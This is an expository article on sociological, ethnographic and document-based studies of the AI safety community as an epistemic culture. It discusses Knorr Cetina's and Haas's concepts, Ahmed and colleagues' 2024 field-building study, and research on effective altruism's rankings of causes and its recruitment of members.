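# Sociological and ethnographic studies of the AI safety community as an epistemic culture

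## What is an epistemic culture, and why describe AI safety as one?

The AI safety community is a network of people and organisations that work on dangers from advanced artificial intelligence and have ties to effective altruism, the rationalist movement or the study of existential risk. Its members work in research institutes, AI companies, foundations, universities and governments. Since about 2023, sociologists, anthropologists and information scholars have studied them much as earlier scholars studied physicists and biologists, asking how the group decides what it knows, who pays for the work and how newcomers learn to take part. These scholars use two similarly named concepts. An *epistemic culture* is the set of practices, tools and social arrangements by which a field comes to count something as known. An *epistemic community* is a network of people with recognised expertise who share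 values, causal beliefs, standards of validity and a policy aim.

The movements behind the network developed separately. Effective altruism (EA), which formed in Oxford around 2010, uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Its early members mostly compared charities that help the very poor. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website for essays on reasoning well that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and around related blogs. Yudkowsky had already been writing about the dangers of machine intelligence for years, so the community discussed AI from the start. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He later founded an institute at Oxford to study such risks.

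Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now, helped connect them. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today. If so, human extinction would prevent all those future lives as well as end the present ones, and even a small reduction in its probability may do more good than a large benefit to people now alive. Anyone who also thinks advanced AI is a likely cause of extinction has a reason to donate money or devote a career to preventing it. Many members don't rely on longtermism, because someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has the same reason if they care only about people already alive.

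### A community and a field of research

"AI safety" also refers to a body of technical work, and many of the people who produce it have no tie to the community. For example, an engineer who publishes a method for stopping an image classifier from misreading an altered road sign is doing AI safety research, but may never have read LessWrong. Some members of the community, such as students who run reading groups on existential risk, may never write a paper.

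*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) treats AI safety as a subfield with a distinctive research culture. It compares AI safety with fair machine learning, which tries to stop automated decisions from treating groups unjustly, and human-in-the-loop autonomy, which designs robots and control systems that operate around people. At the time, AI safety had no independent conference, and its researchers met at workshops attached to the large machine-learning conferences. According to the paper, researchers in each subfield judge work by a different question. AI safety researchers ask whether the designer has modelled every source of human concern as something uncertain that the system can learn. Researchers in fair machine learning ask whether a choice about who gets what has a computable form with clear implications, and those in human-in-the-loop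 autonomy ask whether engineers can know and control the boundary between person and machine.

This description is partial. Dean and colleagues adapted the AI safety question from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Gilbert worked at the Berkeley centre that Russell leads. Many engineers who now test language models would not recognise the description as one of their own culture. But it shows that one can describe the research culture of AI safety while barely mentioning forums, career advice or group loyalties. Dean and colleagues mention philanthropists and existential-risk centres only as parties that had taken an interest in the field.

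A finding about AI safety may describe the community or the research, depending on what the scholar sampled. Interviews at EA conferences sample the community, while counts of co-authors on robustness papers sample the research. If an interviewer reports that human extinction is the central concern of "AI safety", that may be true of the people interviewed but false of most authors in the field. A count of papers couldn't refute the interview finding, nor could the interviews be used to predict the count.

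### How two sciences make knowledge

The phrase "epistemic culture" comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina. Her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) was the first ethnographic study to systematically compare two laboratory cultures, those of experimental high-energy physics and molecular biology. She argued that the two fields have little in common in how they study the world and arrive at results, even though researchers in both call their work empirical and textbooks credit both with the same scientific method.

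The physicists rarely observed the things they studied directly. In *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, a paper on the same two sciences, Knorr Cetina describes UA1 and UA2, two large experiments at CERN, near Geneva, that were approved in 1978 and ended in 1991. After rebuilding their detectors, the teams took data in four runs of about four months each between 1987 and 1990. They spent most of the remaining time on design, installation, testing and analysis. The particles were too small and short-lived to see, so the physicists worked from the electrical traces they left in a detector, and nearly all the traces came from something uninteresting. When the UA2 team searched for the top quark, it expected about forty real events among six million candidates.

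The physicists therefore told Knorr Cetina that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves". To find the strength of the strong nuclear force, for instance, they first measured the ratio of collisions that produced a particle called the W and one jet of debris to collisions that produced a W and no jet. They then simulated both the theory and the detector to calculate what that ratio would be for each possible strength of the force, and reported the strength at which the simulated ratio matched the measured one. This required an intimate knowledge of the detector, and the teams spent more time on understanding their own equipment than on anything to do with data. Borrowing from Foucault, Knorr Cetina called this preoccupation "the care of the self".

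Physicists treated disagreement between theories in the same way. In early 1991 they had about 45 rival descriptions of how quarks and gluons are distributed inside a proton, and could not tell which was right. They ran their analysis with as many of them as they could and entered the spread of the results as an error term. Knorr Cetina found this stunning, because rival theories in sociology or molecular biology split people into camps and never enter an error calculation.

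The molecular biologists worked with their objects by hand all day, growing, freezing and centrifuging cells and breeding mice. They trusted hands-on skill over written instructions, and preferred to learn a technique by visiting a laboratory where it worked. When an experiment failed, they usually tried several variations of the procedure and kept whichever gave a usable result, rather than looking for the cause as a physicist would. Knorr Cetina compared this strategy to blind variation and natural selection. It made sense because biologists have limited knowledge of living organisms and can't always correct for errors by calculation. If the virus that carries DNA into a cell makes the wrong protein, for example, they have to remake the virus.

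An epistemic culture also includes social arrangements. Knorr Cetina's chapters on organisation describe the physics collaboration as a communal enterprise and the biology laboratory as an individual unit under a leader, and one heading about the physicists is "Confidence Pathways and Gossip Circles". On this view, whom researchers trust and what they hear about a colleague's competence are part of how a field produces knowledge.

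To say that AI safety has an epistemic culture, as physics does, is not to criticize it, only to say that its methods of settling questions are worth describing. They are worth describing because, for its first decade and more, the community was trying to understand a machine that did not exist in any version. In the chapter *What Is a Laboratory?* Knorr Cetina starts from the observation that scientists rarely work with objects as they occur in nature, and instead use purified versions, images or traces. Members of the AI safety community had none of these for the machine they feared. They argued, forecast and built small models of the problem, and they needed some way to tell a good argument from a bad one. Capable systems have since given them something to experiment on, though they still have to infer from today's models what later ones will be like.

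The concept fits less well when a scholar studies only the AI safety community, because there is no second group for comparison. Knorr Cetina wrote that comparison lets an ethnographer see differences between fields, which are easier to establish than the essential features of any one field. For example, a scholar might find that members of the community circulate papers before peer review. Machine-learning researchers of every persuasion do this too, but without studying another group, the scholar cannot tell whether the habit is specific to the community or common to the whole discipline.

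### Experts and policy

The other concept comes from the study of international relations. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, wanted to explain how governments come to agree on problems that their officials do not understand, such as the thinning of the ozone layer. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. They may come from different disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists, but they share four things:

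1. Normative beliefs, which give the members a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their domain, from which they work out how a given policy would lead to a given outcome.
3. Notions of validity, meaning criteria internal to the group for weighing and accepting knowledge.
4. A policy enterprise: common practices directed at a set of problems, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will gain.

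Only the notions of validity overlap much with what Knorr Cetina studied. The other items on the list concern the group's goals and its beliefs about how to achieve them.

Haas added a theory of influence to the definition. Officials facing uncertainty ask specialists what causes what, and the answers help to shape what the officials take their country's interests to be. When members of the network establish themselves in ministries and international secretariats, their views become part of the institution and can outlast the circumstances that let them in. A network could have all four defining features and still be ignored, so Haas treated influence as something to test. The contributors to his volume identified each group's members and beliefs and traced what the group did. They then compared policymakers in one country over time, and countries where the experts were active with countries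 where they were not. Of the seven groups in the volume, Haas classed two as merely "epistemic-like". John Ikenberry's study of the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War served as a limiting case, because expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from ordinary politics. Haas concluded that such networks affect the form of particular policies, but that how far governments follow them depends heavily on the distribution of power between states.

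Later work often dropped the comparison. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. A single case can show that experts wanted a policy and that a government adopted it, but it can't easily show that the government would have acted differently without them.

The same problem arises in studies of AI safety. A scholar who spent a year on the community's forums could show that its members share a moral outlook and a vocabulary, cite one another and hope to change the law, but not that they influence ministers or civil servants. By Haas's four features, the scholar may well be right to call them an epistemic community, though outsiders might dispute the "recognised expertise". However, readers who know the literature on ozone and arms control will take the label to mean that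 the network influences governments. To show that, the scholar would need to know what officials believed before they met the experts, who else was advising them, and what happened where no such experts were available. Both terms appear in the 2024 paper on AI safety by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, so readers have to ask whether the evidence for each finding concerns practice or influence. Influence isn't evidence of distinctive practices either, since a group with ordinary standards of evidence might sway a legislature because it has money or good timing.

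### Ethnography, and a precedent in AI

People give incomplete accounts of their own work, which is the main reason to observe it directly. Ethnography is the study of a group through long presence among its members. *How to Study Religion?*, a guide to research methods that draws on Latin American religions, says the classic form involves prolonged observation, participation in at least the group's main activities, and interviews. Classic fieldworkers stayed for months or years, but many researchers in health and social care now make short or intermittent visits, according to *Combining ethnography and conversation analysis to explore interaction in dementia care settings*. Ethnographers also use documents and diaries. A study based only on documents or only on interviews can be valuable, but it lacks direct observation of people at work.

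Ethnographers also have to reflect on their own relation to the people they study. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, an anthropological study of nanoscientists, treats a lack of technical training as a possible advantage, because people are often more relaxed with an outsider who has no stake in their work. *'I could be one of them'*, based on fieldwork among specialists in running elections, raises the opposite concern, that someone who studies experts shares too much of their knowledge to keep a stranger's distance, and that the analysis may fail without it. Some scholars of the AI safety community also have sympathies in AI ethics, the research and advocacy centred on documented harms of AI such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse, while others have friends in EA. Either attachment will make some things easier to notice than others.

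Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who spent 1987–88 at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, did this kind of fieldwork in AI a generation earlier. Her subjects built expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules. A "knowledge engineer", usually a graduate student, worked with a specialist, such as a doctor, to turn the specialist's reasoning into these rules one at a time. In *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection of essays published after she died in 1997, Forsythe examines what such engineers assume about users and about knowledge when they write software.

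*Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy's student essay for a course on the history of computing, summarises Forsythe's answer. The engineers thought the nature of knowledge was nearly obvious and took it to be something that an expert has and a novice lacks, that sits in one person's head, reduces to formal rules and holds everywhere. Social scientists regard much of it as tacit and dependent on the setting and the people in it. The engineers also relied on interviews, often with a single expert, whereas an anthropologist would have checked what the expert said against what the expert did. Forsythe argued that the engineers' unexamined assumptions contributed to a known weakness of their programs, which performed well within their rules but failed on cases just outside them. The engineers considered this a purely technical fault. She also argued that they left out whole parts of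 their own work when they described it.

Forsythe's critics raised a difficulty that any study of this kind has to address. Roy objected that her informants seemed not to know how the rest of AI thought about knowledge, since other researchers in the field had written openly that every formal representation leaves something out. He suggested instead that the engineers came to think of knowledge as rules because they worked all day with software that accepted only formal rules. If he is right, what Forsythe took for a belief of the engineers was largely an effect of their tools. James Fleck also published a response to her, which *Studying Those Who Study Us* prints with her reply. The book's page on AcaWiki, a wiki of summaries of academic work, describes her in that exchange as an unabashedly critical scholar.

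Forsythe knew her position was unusual. Anthropologists had traditionally held more power than the people they described, but she had less power than the people in the laboratories. She depended on them, and they could read and answer what she wrote. Both her parents were computer scientists, and one essay in the book discusses her experience of doing fieldwork in their discipline.

Later ethnographers of AI also went to laboratories. In a 2015 article in *Social Studies of Science*, Hoffman examined how members of two academic AI laboratories handled the tension between scientific understanding and usable technology. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl followed computer-vision researchers at several sites as they developed models and assembled the datasets used to test them. The people in these studies had a common discipline and workplaces that an observer could visit. Members of the AI safety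 community often have neither, but they do so much of their arguing in writing that a scholar can learn a good deal about them without observing them in person.

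## What did the 2024 study of AI safety field-building do and claim?

In April 2024 the online journal *First Monday* published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. They started the research in 2022 as colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and a preprint circulated in 2023. "Field-building" is the AI safety community's own term for deliberate work to enlarge and shape a research field through grants, training, events and career advice.

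Ahmed had trained in information studies and written her dissertation on China's social credit system. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says she turned to AI safety after talk of an AI race between the United States and China began shifting to a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would outperform people at most tasks. In her view, belief in AGI was drawing far more money than work on the everyday harms of AI, and she wanted to know why.

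Ahmed and colleagues ask how social, intellectual and organisational practices build and sustain the AI safety community. They assume there is one community to study, and they defend that assumption. They contend that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into "one coherent" epistemic community, meaning one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This definition is less demanding than Haas's because it doesn't mention recognised expertise or a policy aim.

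### Starting from one funder's grants

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that the team set out to learn who does AI safety work and "started by looking at" the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried financed this longtermist grant-maker with money from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund was active in 2022 and dissolved after FTX went bankrupt that November.

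The fund was a sensible place to begin because the community has no membership list, and a funder's grants at least name people and organisations that somebody thought worth funding. The team noticed that many people attracted to the field had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. Many had also read the same few books, which Ahmed calls the community's canon. These include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism.

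A study that begins from the fund's grantees will tend to find organisations with ties to one another, and will make the people in AI safety look more alike than they are, because a foundation that gives money to further longtermism mostly reaches people who have heard of it. An engineer whom a carmaker pays to make its vision system more reliable, or a professor with a government grant for the same work, would have had little reason to apply. Such a study also cannot show what share of AI safety research the community accounts for.

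This bias matters much less for an account of how the community's practices work. To describe the advice on a career website, for example, a researcher only has to read the site, however they found it. The team also saw the community at a time of unusual expansion, since in 2022 the fund was spending heavily and the community was growing.

### The four sites

Ahmed and colleagues support their claim by analysing four kinds of activity, which they call "sites". The first combines web forums with career advising. For career advising, the team looked early on at 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist website that helps people choose work by its benefit to the world. It rates problems higher if they are large (importance), if more work would help (tractability), and if few people are doing that work (neglectedness). According to Ahmed on Overthink, the site's argument for AI safety was that plenty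 of people worked on AI ethics, while nobody worked on existential risk. Readers persuaded by this argument could find jobs to apply for on the site's job board, which listed posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the UK government.

Ahmed argues that the case for calling AI safety neglected has since collapsed, because so much money has gone into it. A member of the community could answer that neglect also depends on the size of the problem, so someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility may still find the budget small. Her question about what the community will do with its new power applies whether or not the field is still neglected.

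Forum members post research that no journal has reviewed. Ahmed says they feel such urgency that they build on one another's posts very quickly. Speed helps when the technology changes every few months, but an error can also spread through several later posts before anyone with different training looks at the original.

Forecasting is the second site. Members attach dates and probabilities to events such as the arrival of AGI, often on websites built for the purpose but also in many other settings. In the expert interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer asked for a 60% or 90% confidence interval for the date of the first AI that could do roughly all economically valuable cognitive work more cheaply than a human, and for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Ahmed's doubt about forecasting concerns accountability. Some members expect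 either catastrophe or utopia within three to five years, and she wonders what they will say when those years have passed. That is a fair question for someone who was certain, but if someone gave the event a one-in-four chance, its failure to happen wouldn't necessarily show that they were wrong. A long run of such forecasts would show whether their probabilities deserve trust.

The team used research papers, the third site, to study how the community's moral claims turn into technical solutions. They wrote that the community's research and policy proposals had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and did not engage with work outside its ideological and disciplinary boundaries. On Overthink, Ahmed gave the example of watermarking, which hides a pattern in a model's output so that software can later detect that a machine wrote it. She thought watermarking was a valuable fix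 for a limited problem, but she doubted that it would prevent any of the disasters the community worries about, and she disliked the heroic story that came with it.

The gap Ahmed points to is real, but it is not enough for a criticism, because most of a cancer biologist's weekly work also looks small beside the aim of curing cancer. The criticism also has to show that the small steps don't add up, and Ahmed begins to make that argument. She reports that critical colleagues in computer science find the community's terms so vague that hardly anything could count as a measurable sign of a safer system. They contrast this with systems engineering, where people who certify an aircraft know what it is for and what would count as a failure.

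The fourth site is prize competitions, in which a funder sets a problem or an essay question and pays for the best answers. For example, in September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of the risk from AI. Anyone can enter, which ought to make these competitions a good way for outsiders to correct the community. But the funder chooses the question and the judges, so an entrant who thinks the question itself is mistaken has a hard time winning.

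### How the practices reinforce one another

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these practices together sustain the community, because those that bring people in also produce its knowledge, and vice versa. Their introduction illustrates how this might work with an imagined computer science student. She joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums where people debate the future of AI, and decides to make a career of reducing its risks. She takes a job at a company that builds large language models, and in the evenings reads papers on making those models safer that other members have posted to the same forums. At the end she realises that the community behind her decisions increasingly shapes how industry, universities, the media and policymakers think about AI.

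The authors say that this composite approximates a very real path, but it doesn't show how many people follow it, or how many read the book, attend two meetings and then go into another field, such as databases. The students who stay may have worked on AI anyway, in which case the community influenced their concerns more than their choice of career.

The fall of FTX offers a rough test of the authors' view that the community rests on many practices at once. If the Future Fund's money had been holding the community together, losing it should have done visible damage, yet the authors found the community "still going strong". But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX went bankrupt, and Ahmed says its performance made previously sceptical people on the fringes of the community suddenly very concerned. Because public attention arrived just as the money vanished, and other funders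 kept giving, the episode can't show how much the forums, job boards and prizes contributed to the community's survival.

The second half of the thesis is that members' dispersal through the tech industry, academia and policy organisations "ensures their continued input" into the global debate about AI. This is a modest claim, since people can contribute to a debate without influencing its outcome. Elsewhere in the introduction, the authors claim more strongly that talk of existential risk in the news has spurred policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic to turn to this community for solutions. They take up outside influence in their discussion, after the four sites, but evidence from the sites can't establish it because all four lie within the community.

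Ahmed's own observations suggest that the community is only partly coherent. On Overthink, she described most of the people she had interviewed as very earnest, and said that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. During fieldwork in China in 2019, she had met people from the Bay Area who wore effective altruist merchandise but told her that they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. Many of them seemed to want somewhere to discuss these ideas and be taken seriously. The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* also revealed more disagreement on important questions than someone outside the field might infer.

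There is good evidence that people in the AI safety community share venues, reading and habits of argument, but they could share all of these without sharing values. The evidence for "clearly-defined shared values" is weaker, and starting from one longtermist fund was likely to make values look more widely shared than they are.

### Was it an ethnography?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of research norms for the field, calls the 2024 study an ethnography and describes its authors as observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Watching a forum can be ethnography if the researcher stays long enough and talks to the regular posters. But the word does not appear in the 2024 paper's abstract or introduction, where the authors promise a "rich analytical description" and refer to their study's "initial landscape" of the culture.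 In describing how the work began, Ahmed mentions a fund, a job board, books and forum posts. She knew members of the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, but she was not doing fieldwork then, and the team's interviews belong to a separate study.

On this evidence, the paper is a study of documents and public websites. It may have been labelled ethnographic because Ahmed herself is described that way. UCLA DataX calls her "a careful ethnographer", and Luma's notice for a later talk, *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, mentions new fieldwork on the utopian and dystopian imaginaries of AI engineers in the United States. Ahmed also names Forsythe as a model and says she asks Forsythe's question about AI safety: what do people think they are doing when they do it?

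The label affects how much confidence some findings deserve. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Ahmed and colleagues note that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Public posts contain some evidence of this, for instance when an author cites a well-known member instead of giving an argument. But much of this reliance is private, such as when someone asks a friend whether an applicant is any good, or decides not to read a draft because of who wrote it. A reader of websites sees little of that, so long observation would add a great deal to this finding.

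The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether features such as job boards and prize competitions are distinctive to AI safety. Many professions have job boards, and machine learning has a long tradition of competitions with cash prizes. Ahmed and colleagues say they will not explore parallel communities in depth because they want to describe this one well, which is reasonable for a first study.

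Ahmed borrows the idea of "computing as synecdoche", which holds that a computer system with bad social effects can reveal what was already wrong with the institution that uses it. An algorithm that wrongly denies people welfare, for example, may show how the welfare office had always treated them. She applies this idea to the philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations that have grown up around AI safety. When people ask her whether the community distorts such institutions, she answers that it uses them as they were designed to be used. If she is right, much of what the study describes is how any well-funded cause operates in the United States, and finding what is distinctive about AI safety would require comparing it with another cause.

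Two of the study's five authors, Ahlawat and Winecoff, were also studying a group that could serve as a comparison. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), they and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals who work on AI ethics in industry. They wanted to find out whether companies' ethical commitments lead to meaningful changes in products, so the results can't be compared directly with those from the four sites. A researcher could ask both groups where they learned of their jobs, whose papers they trust without checking, and what would persuade them that a system had become safer.

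### The special issue and the paper's readers

*First Monday* published the paper in a special issue, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024). In their *Introduction for the special issue*, the editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists appear to limit what anyone can say in mainstream computer science publications. On this view, shaping how people talk about the AI industry is a form of power that computer scientists cannot name from inside their own discipline. The issue ranges well beyond AI safety, and dblp's *First Monday, Volume 29* (2024) lists papers on undersea cables in Africa, robot rights, and automated content moderation during the Sheikh Jarrah crisis.

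Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres wrote about much the same people as Ahmed and colleagues. Their subject is what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a set of movements that runs from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, and they connect the pursuit of AGI with eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue about where these ideas came from and what is wrong with them, while Ahmed and colleagues mostly describe how a community operates, so a reader could accept the description and reject the argument.

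The editors' frame doesn't fit the AI safety community perfectly either. Some members work for those industrialists, and others want to stop them. On Overthink, Ahmed mentions the second group, who want development to halt until there are proper safeguards, and says it is not particularly well funded. She adds Gebru's objection that these people still add to the hype because they too insist that the systems are enormously powerful.

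Members of the community seem to have been mildly puzzled by the paper. A reader who had no part in the study shared its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where the post drew three comments. One person found the introduction hard to read and couldn't find the main takeaway, the poster explained that it was not their paper, and the last comment was about formatting. Nobody disputed a finding. Three comments are too few to represent the community, but the complaint about the takeaway makes some sense. People who found their jobs through 80,000 Hours and post their drafts on a forum may already have known that careers and forums support each other.

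In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini cite the paper while arguing for a broader definition of the field that would include harms such as bias. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* credits Ahmed and colleagues with identifying a small group's outsized influence on policy and a risk of "monoculture", but regrets that they set no minimum standards for research. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the paper for the claim that an epistemic culture "drives much of today's research" and policymaking, but a study of forums, forecasts, papers and prizes cannot support a claim that broad. Ahmed says the team's research also partly inspired *Washington Post* reporting on AI safety groups at universities.

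Ahmed's language has grown stronger since. The notice for a talk in Santa Cruz, Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), lists the same four sites in almost the same words, under a subtitle about "the Rise of Epistemic Monoculture". The notes to a podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, summarise her view that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains the community. Unlike "epistemic culture", "monoculture" is a criticism, because it implies that other ways of thinking have disappeared or never developed. Showing that would require measuring the variety of views in the field at two different times, or comparing it with the variety in another field.

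Ahmed is less partisan than those titles suggest. Asked on Overthink where she stood, she said that no existing label fitted her and that treating AI ethics as the opposite of AI safety had never made sense to her. She also said she agreed with a friend who moves between believers and sceptics. The friend thinks that things could get really weird really soon and doesn't want to discard everything the community is working on.

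### The companion studies of alignment

The same five people began a second project while the 2024 paper was still in preparation. *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a seminar notice from Princeton CITP, describes it as research on the emerging work practices of people in AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems act according to human values or intentions. Ahmed wanted to know what alignment researchers do day to day, and how they can tell whether they are making progress on a problem they say may decide the future of humanity.

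This project is based on interviews with alignment researchers around the world who work in companies, universities and nonprofits. It would answer several objections to the first study, because people can say in an interview what they never post on a forum. Ahmed was due to share preliminary findings at Santa Cruz in May 2025, and that October TU Delft's *Destabilize AI Seminar* (2025) still listed the study as in progress, under the title "The Work of 'Aligning' Artificial Intelligence".

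In a related paper, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a different team (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used a different method. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see what their authors take values to be. Three of the team work at Google Research or Google DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. They started with four papers that each had more than a thousand citations, collected 576 papers that cited them, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. They then asked the same questions of each paper: does it define value, does it recognise one kind of value or several, and does it treat values as measurable?

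The list of questions changed as they read. They had assumed that papers about value alignment would discuss human values, and added the question about definitions only after a first reading showed how few did. They also added a question about whether the researchers had consulted any people, after finding that many used language models in place of human judges.

Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences instead, usually by recording which of two outputs someone liked better. Smart and colleagues trace this to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that we can infer what people value from what they choose. They worry that a choice between two options loses most of what made it a matter of value. If a rater prefers a polite refusal to a blunt but useful answer, for example, the record doesn't show whether the rater cared about courtesy or safety, or was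 simply tired.

Some of this result comes from how the team gathered its sample. One of the four starting papers has "Human Preferences" in its title, and the other three helped establish the practice of training language models on people's comparisons of their outputs. Papers that cite these four will tend to use preferences. If the team had started from philosophical work on alignment, it would probably have found more definitions. The finding is sound for the literature that grew up around those four papers, but it concerns published research on alignment rather than the community that Ahmed and her Princeton colleagues described.

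## What have interviews, fieldwork and document studies found?

Interviews can reveal why someone took up a subject or what they privately doubt about it, which published papers and websites rarely record. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) relies largely on interviews to compare AI safety with two other causes that effective altruists support, treating tropical diseases and growing meat from animal cells. Each author had begun a separate study. Taillandier's was a history of the politics of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to change the human condition fundamentally through technology. Between 2016 and 2021, Taillandier interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk studies and transhumanism, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. The joint paper added 15 interviews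 on AI safety.

All three cases come from inside effective altruism, so the comparison can show how AI safety differs from the movement's other causes but not how the movement differs from other philanthropy.

### How effective altruists rank causes

Taillandier and colleagues use the term "philanthropic metric work" for making tools that classify, compare and rank charities and donations. This work includes deciding what goes into a ranking as well as doing the calculations. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), estimated how much good an extra dollar of research funding for neglected tropical diseases would do. Health campaigners had adopted that label in the early 2000s to distinguish diseases such as leprosy and dengue from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which attracted far more money. Dalton included those three, on the grounds that they too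 were underfunded. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical disease, yet his definition of neglect competed with that of specialists.

The people who used these rankings were often unsure of them. One interviewee described large expected values as "kind of like magic numbers". Another said that randomised trials took a lot of money and effort, often found barely any difference, and had left people tired of that level of rigour. Cultured meat offered even less to measure, since hardly anyone had sold any. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that ranks animal charities, recommended two cultured-meat organisations despite the uncertainty. It called its own calculation for one too speculative, and when the other predicted competitive prices in about a decade, it suggested 10 to 70 years.

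AI safety is the extreme case. Effective altruists judged it by the same three criteria of importance, tractability and neglectedness, but its importance was so great that it could make up for almost any doubt about tractability. Suppose a grant has one chance in a billion of saving a future that would contain a hundred trillion people. Its expected benefit is 100,000 lives, which is more than most health programmes can offer. If the true chance is a thousand times smaller, the benefit falls to 100 lives. The donor can't run a trial to find out which figure is right, and so has to rely on judgement for the number that most affects the ranking.

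### Why people chose AI safety

The interviewees who discussed AI safety described it mainly as a moral choice. A graduate student in computer science had at first rejected the arguments because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much the lives of possible future people matter. A computer science professor who had stayed away from the subject said that if he were a better person, he might spend more time on it, but he would lose his funding and could no longer support as many students.

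Members also admitted that the case was speculative. A fellow of Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford recalled that effective altruism had started with global health, where it could measure the cost of saving a life fairly precisely. Counting astronomical numbers of future people made malaria and deworming look less important. He hoped he and his colleagues were following the evidence and that this was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

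The disagreement with leaders was about whether AI safety should be the top priority. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, long the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and now called Coefficient Giving, said the leadership had become more interested in existential risk and that this perhaps felt out of touch to the rest of the movement. This is good evidence of a dispute within effective altruism, but weaker evidence of dissent among people who work on AI safety, most of whom presumably agreed with the leaders.

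These findings come from a small part of the material. The AI safety case quotes only about five people, and a reader can't tell how many of the others agreed with them. The original 46 interviews also ended in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The graduate student needed population ethics because the danger seemed remote, but by 2022 some influential members thought the danger was close enough that they recommended dropping longtermism from the movement's introductory pitch.

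### Public-facing and core effective altruism

Gleiberman (2023), then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, decided against interviewing members of the effective altruism community for *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*. The Centre for Effective Altruism advised members to consult it before speaking to journalists or researchers, and she reasoned that they would be less candid with her than they already were with one another on public forums. For four years she read what they wrote without opening an account or posting anything.

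She collected more than 12,000 texts and based the paper on 4,836 of them. Of these, 1,197 came from three forums: 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia, a defunct forum for utilitarians where several founders of the movement had posted. She also read the websites of more than 233 organisations and about 90 individuals, along with conference schedules, syllabuses, tax forms and grant databases. She used web archives to recover deleted pages and see how mission statements had changed.

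From these she concluded that effective altruism had always had two versions. The "public-facing" version, to use the movement's term, was about giving money to proven charities that help the very poor. The core version, for committed members, was about existential risk and AI. Both versions used the same phrases. In the public version, "impartiality" meant that a child's life matters equally wherever the child lives, and in the core version it meant that the child's life matters equally whenever the child lives. Being open to unusual ideas meant funding treatments for diarrhoea instead of a popular local charity in the public version, and taking superintelligence seriously in the core one. Gleiberman borrows a term from a 1939 study of propaganda and calls phrases like "doing good" "glittering generalities", which listeners approve of before asking what the speaker means.

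She argues that this vocabulary helped move people from one version to the other. CEA described its outreach as a funnel, with a large casual audience at the top and a few highly committed people at the bottom. A recruit could move down it by accepting one small extension of a familiar principle at a time, and might end up holding a position they would have rejected at the start.

Her best evidence is that some insiders recommended this approach in writing. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity, wrote that the future 80,000 Hours should talk publicly about lives saved and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. Other insiders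 objected, including the blogger Ozy Brennan, who complained in 2017 that people who gave only to an AI safety organisation were writing introductions full of examples about global poverty.

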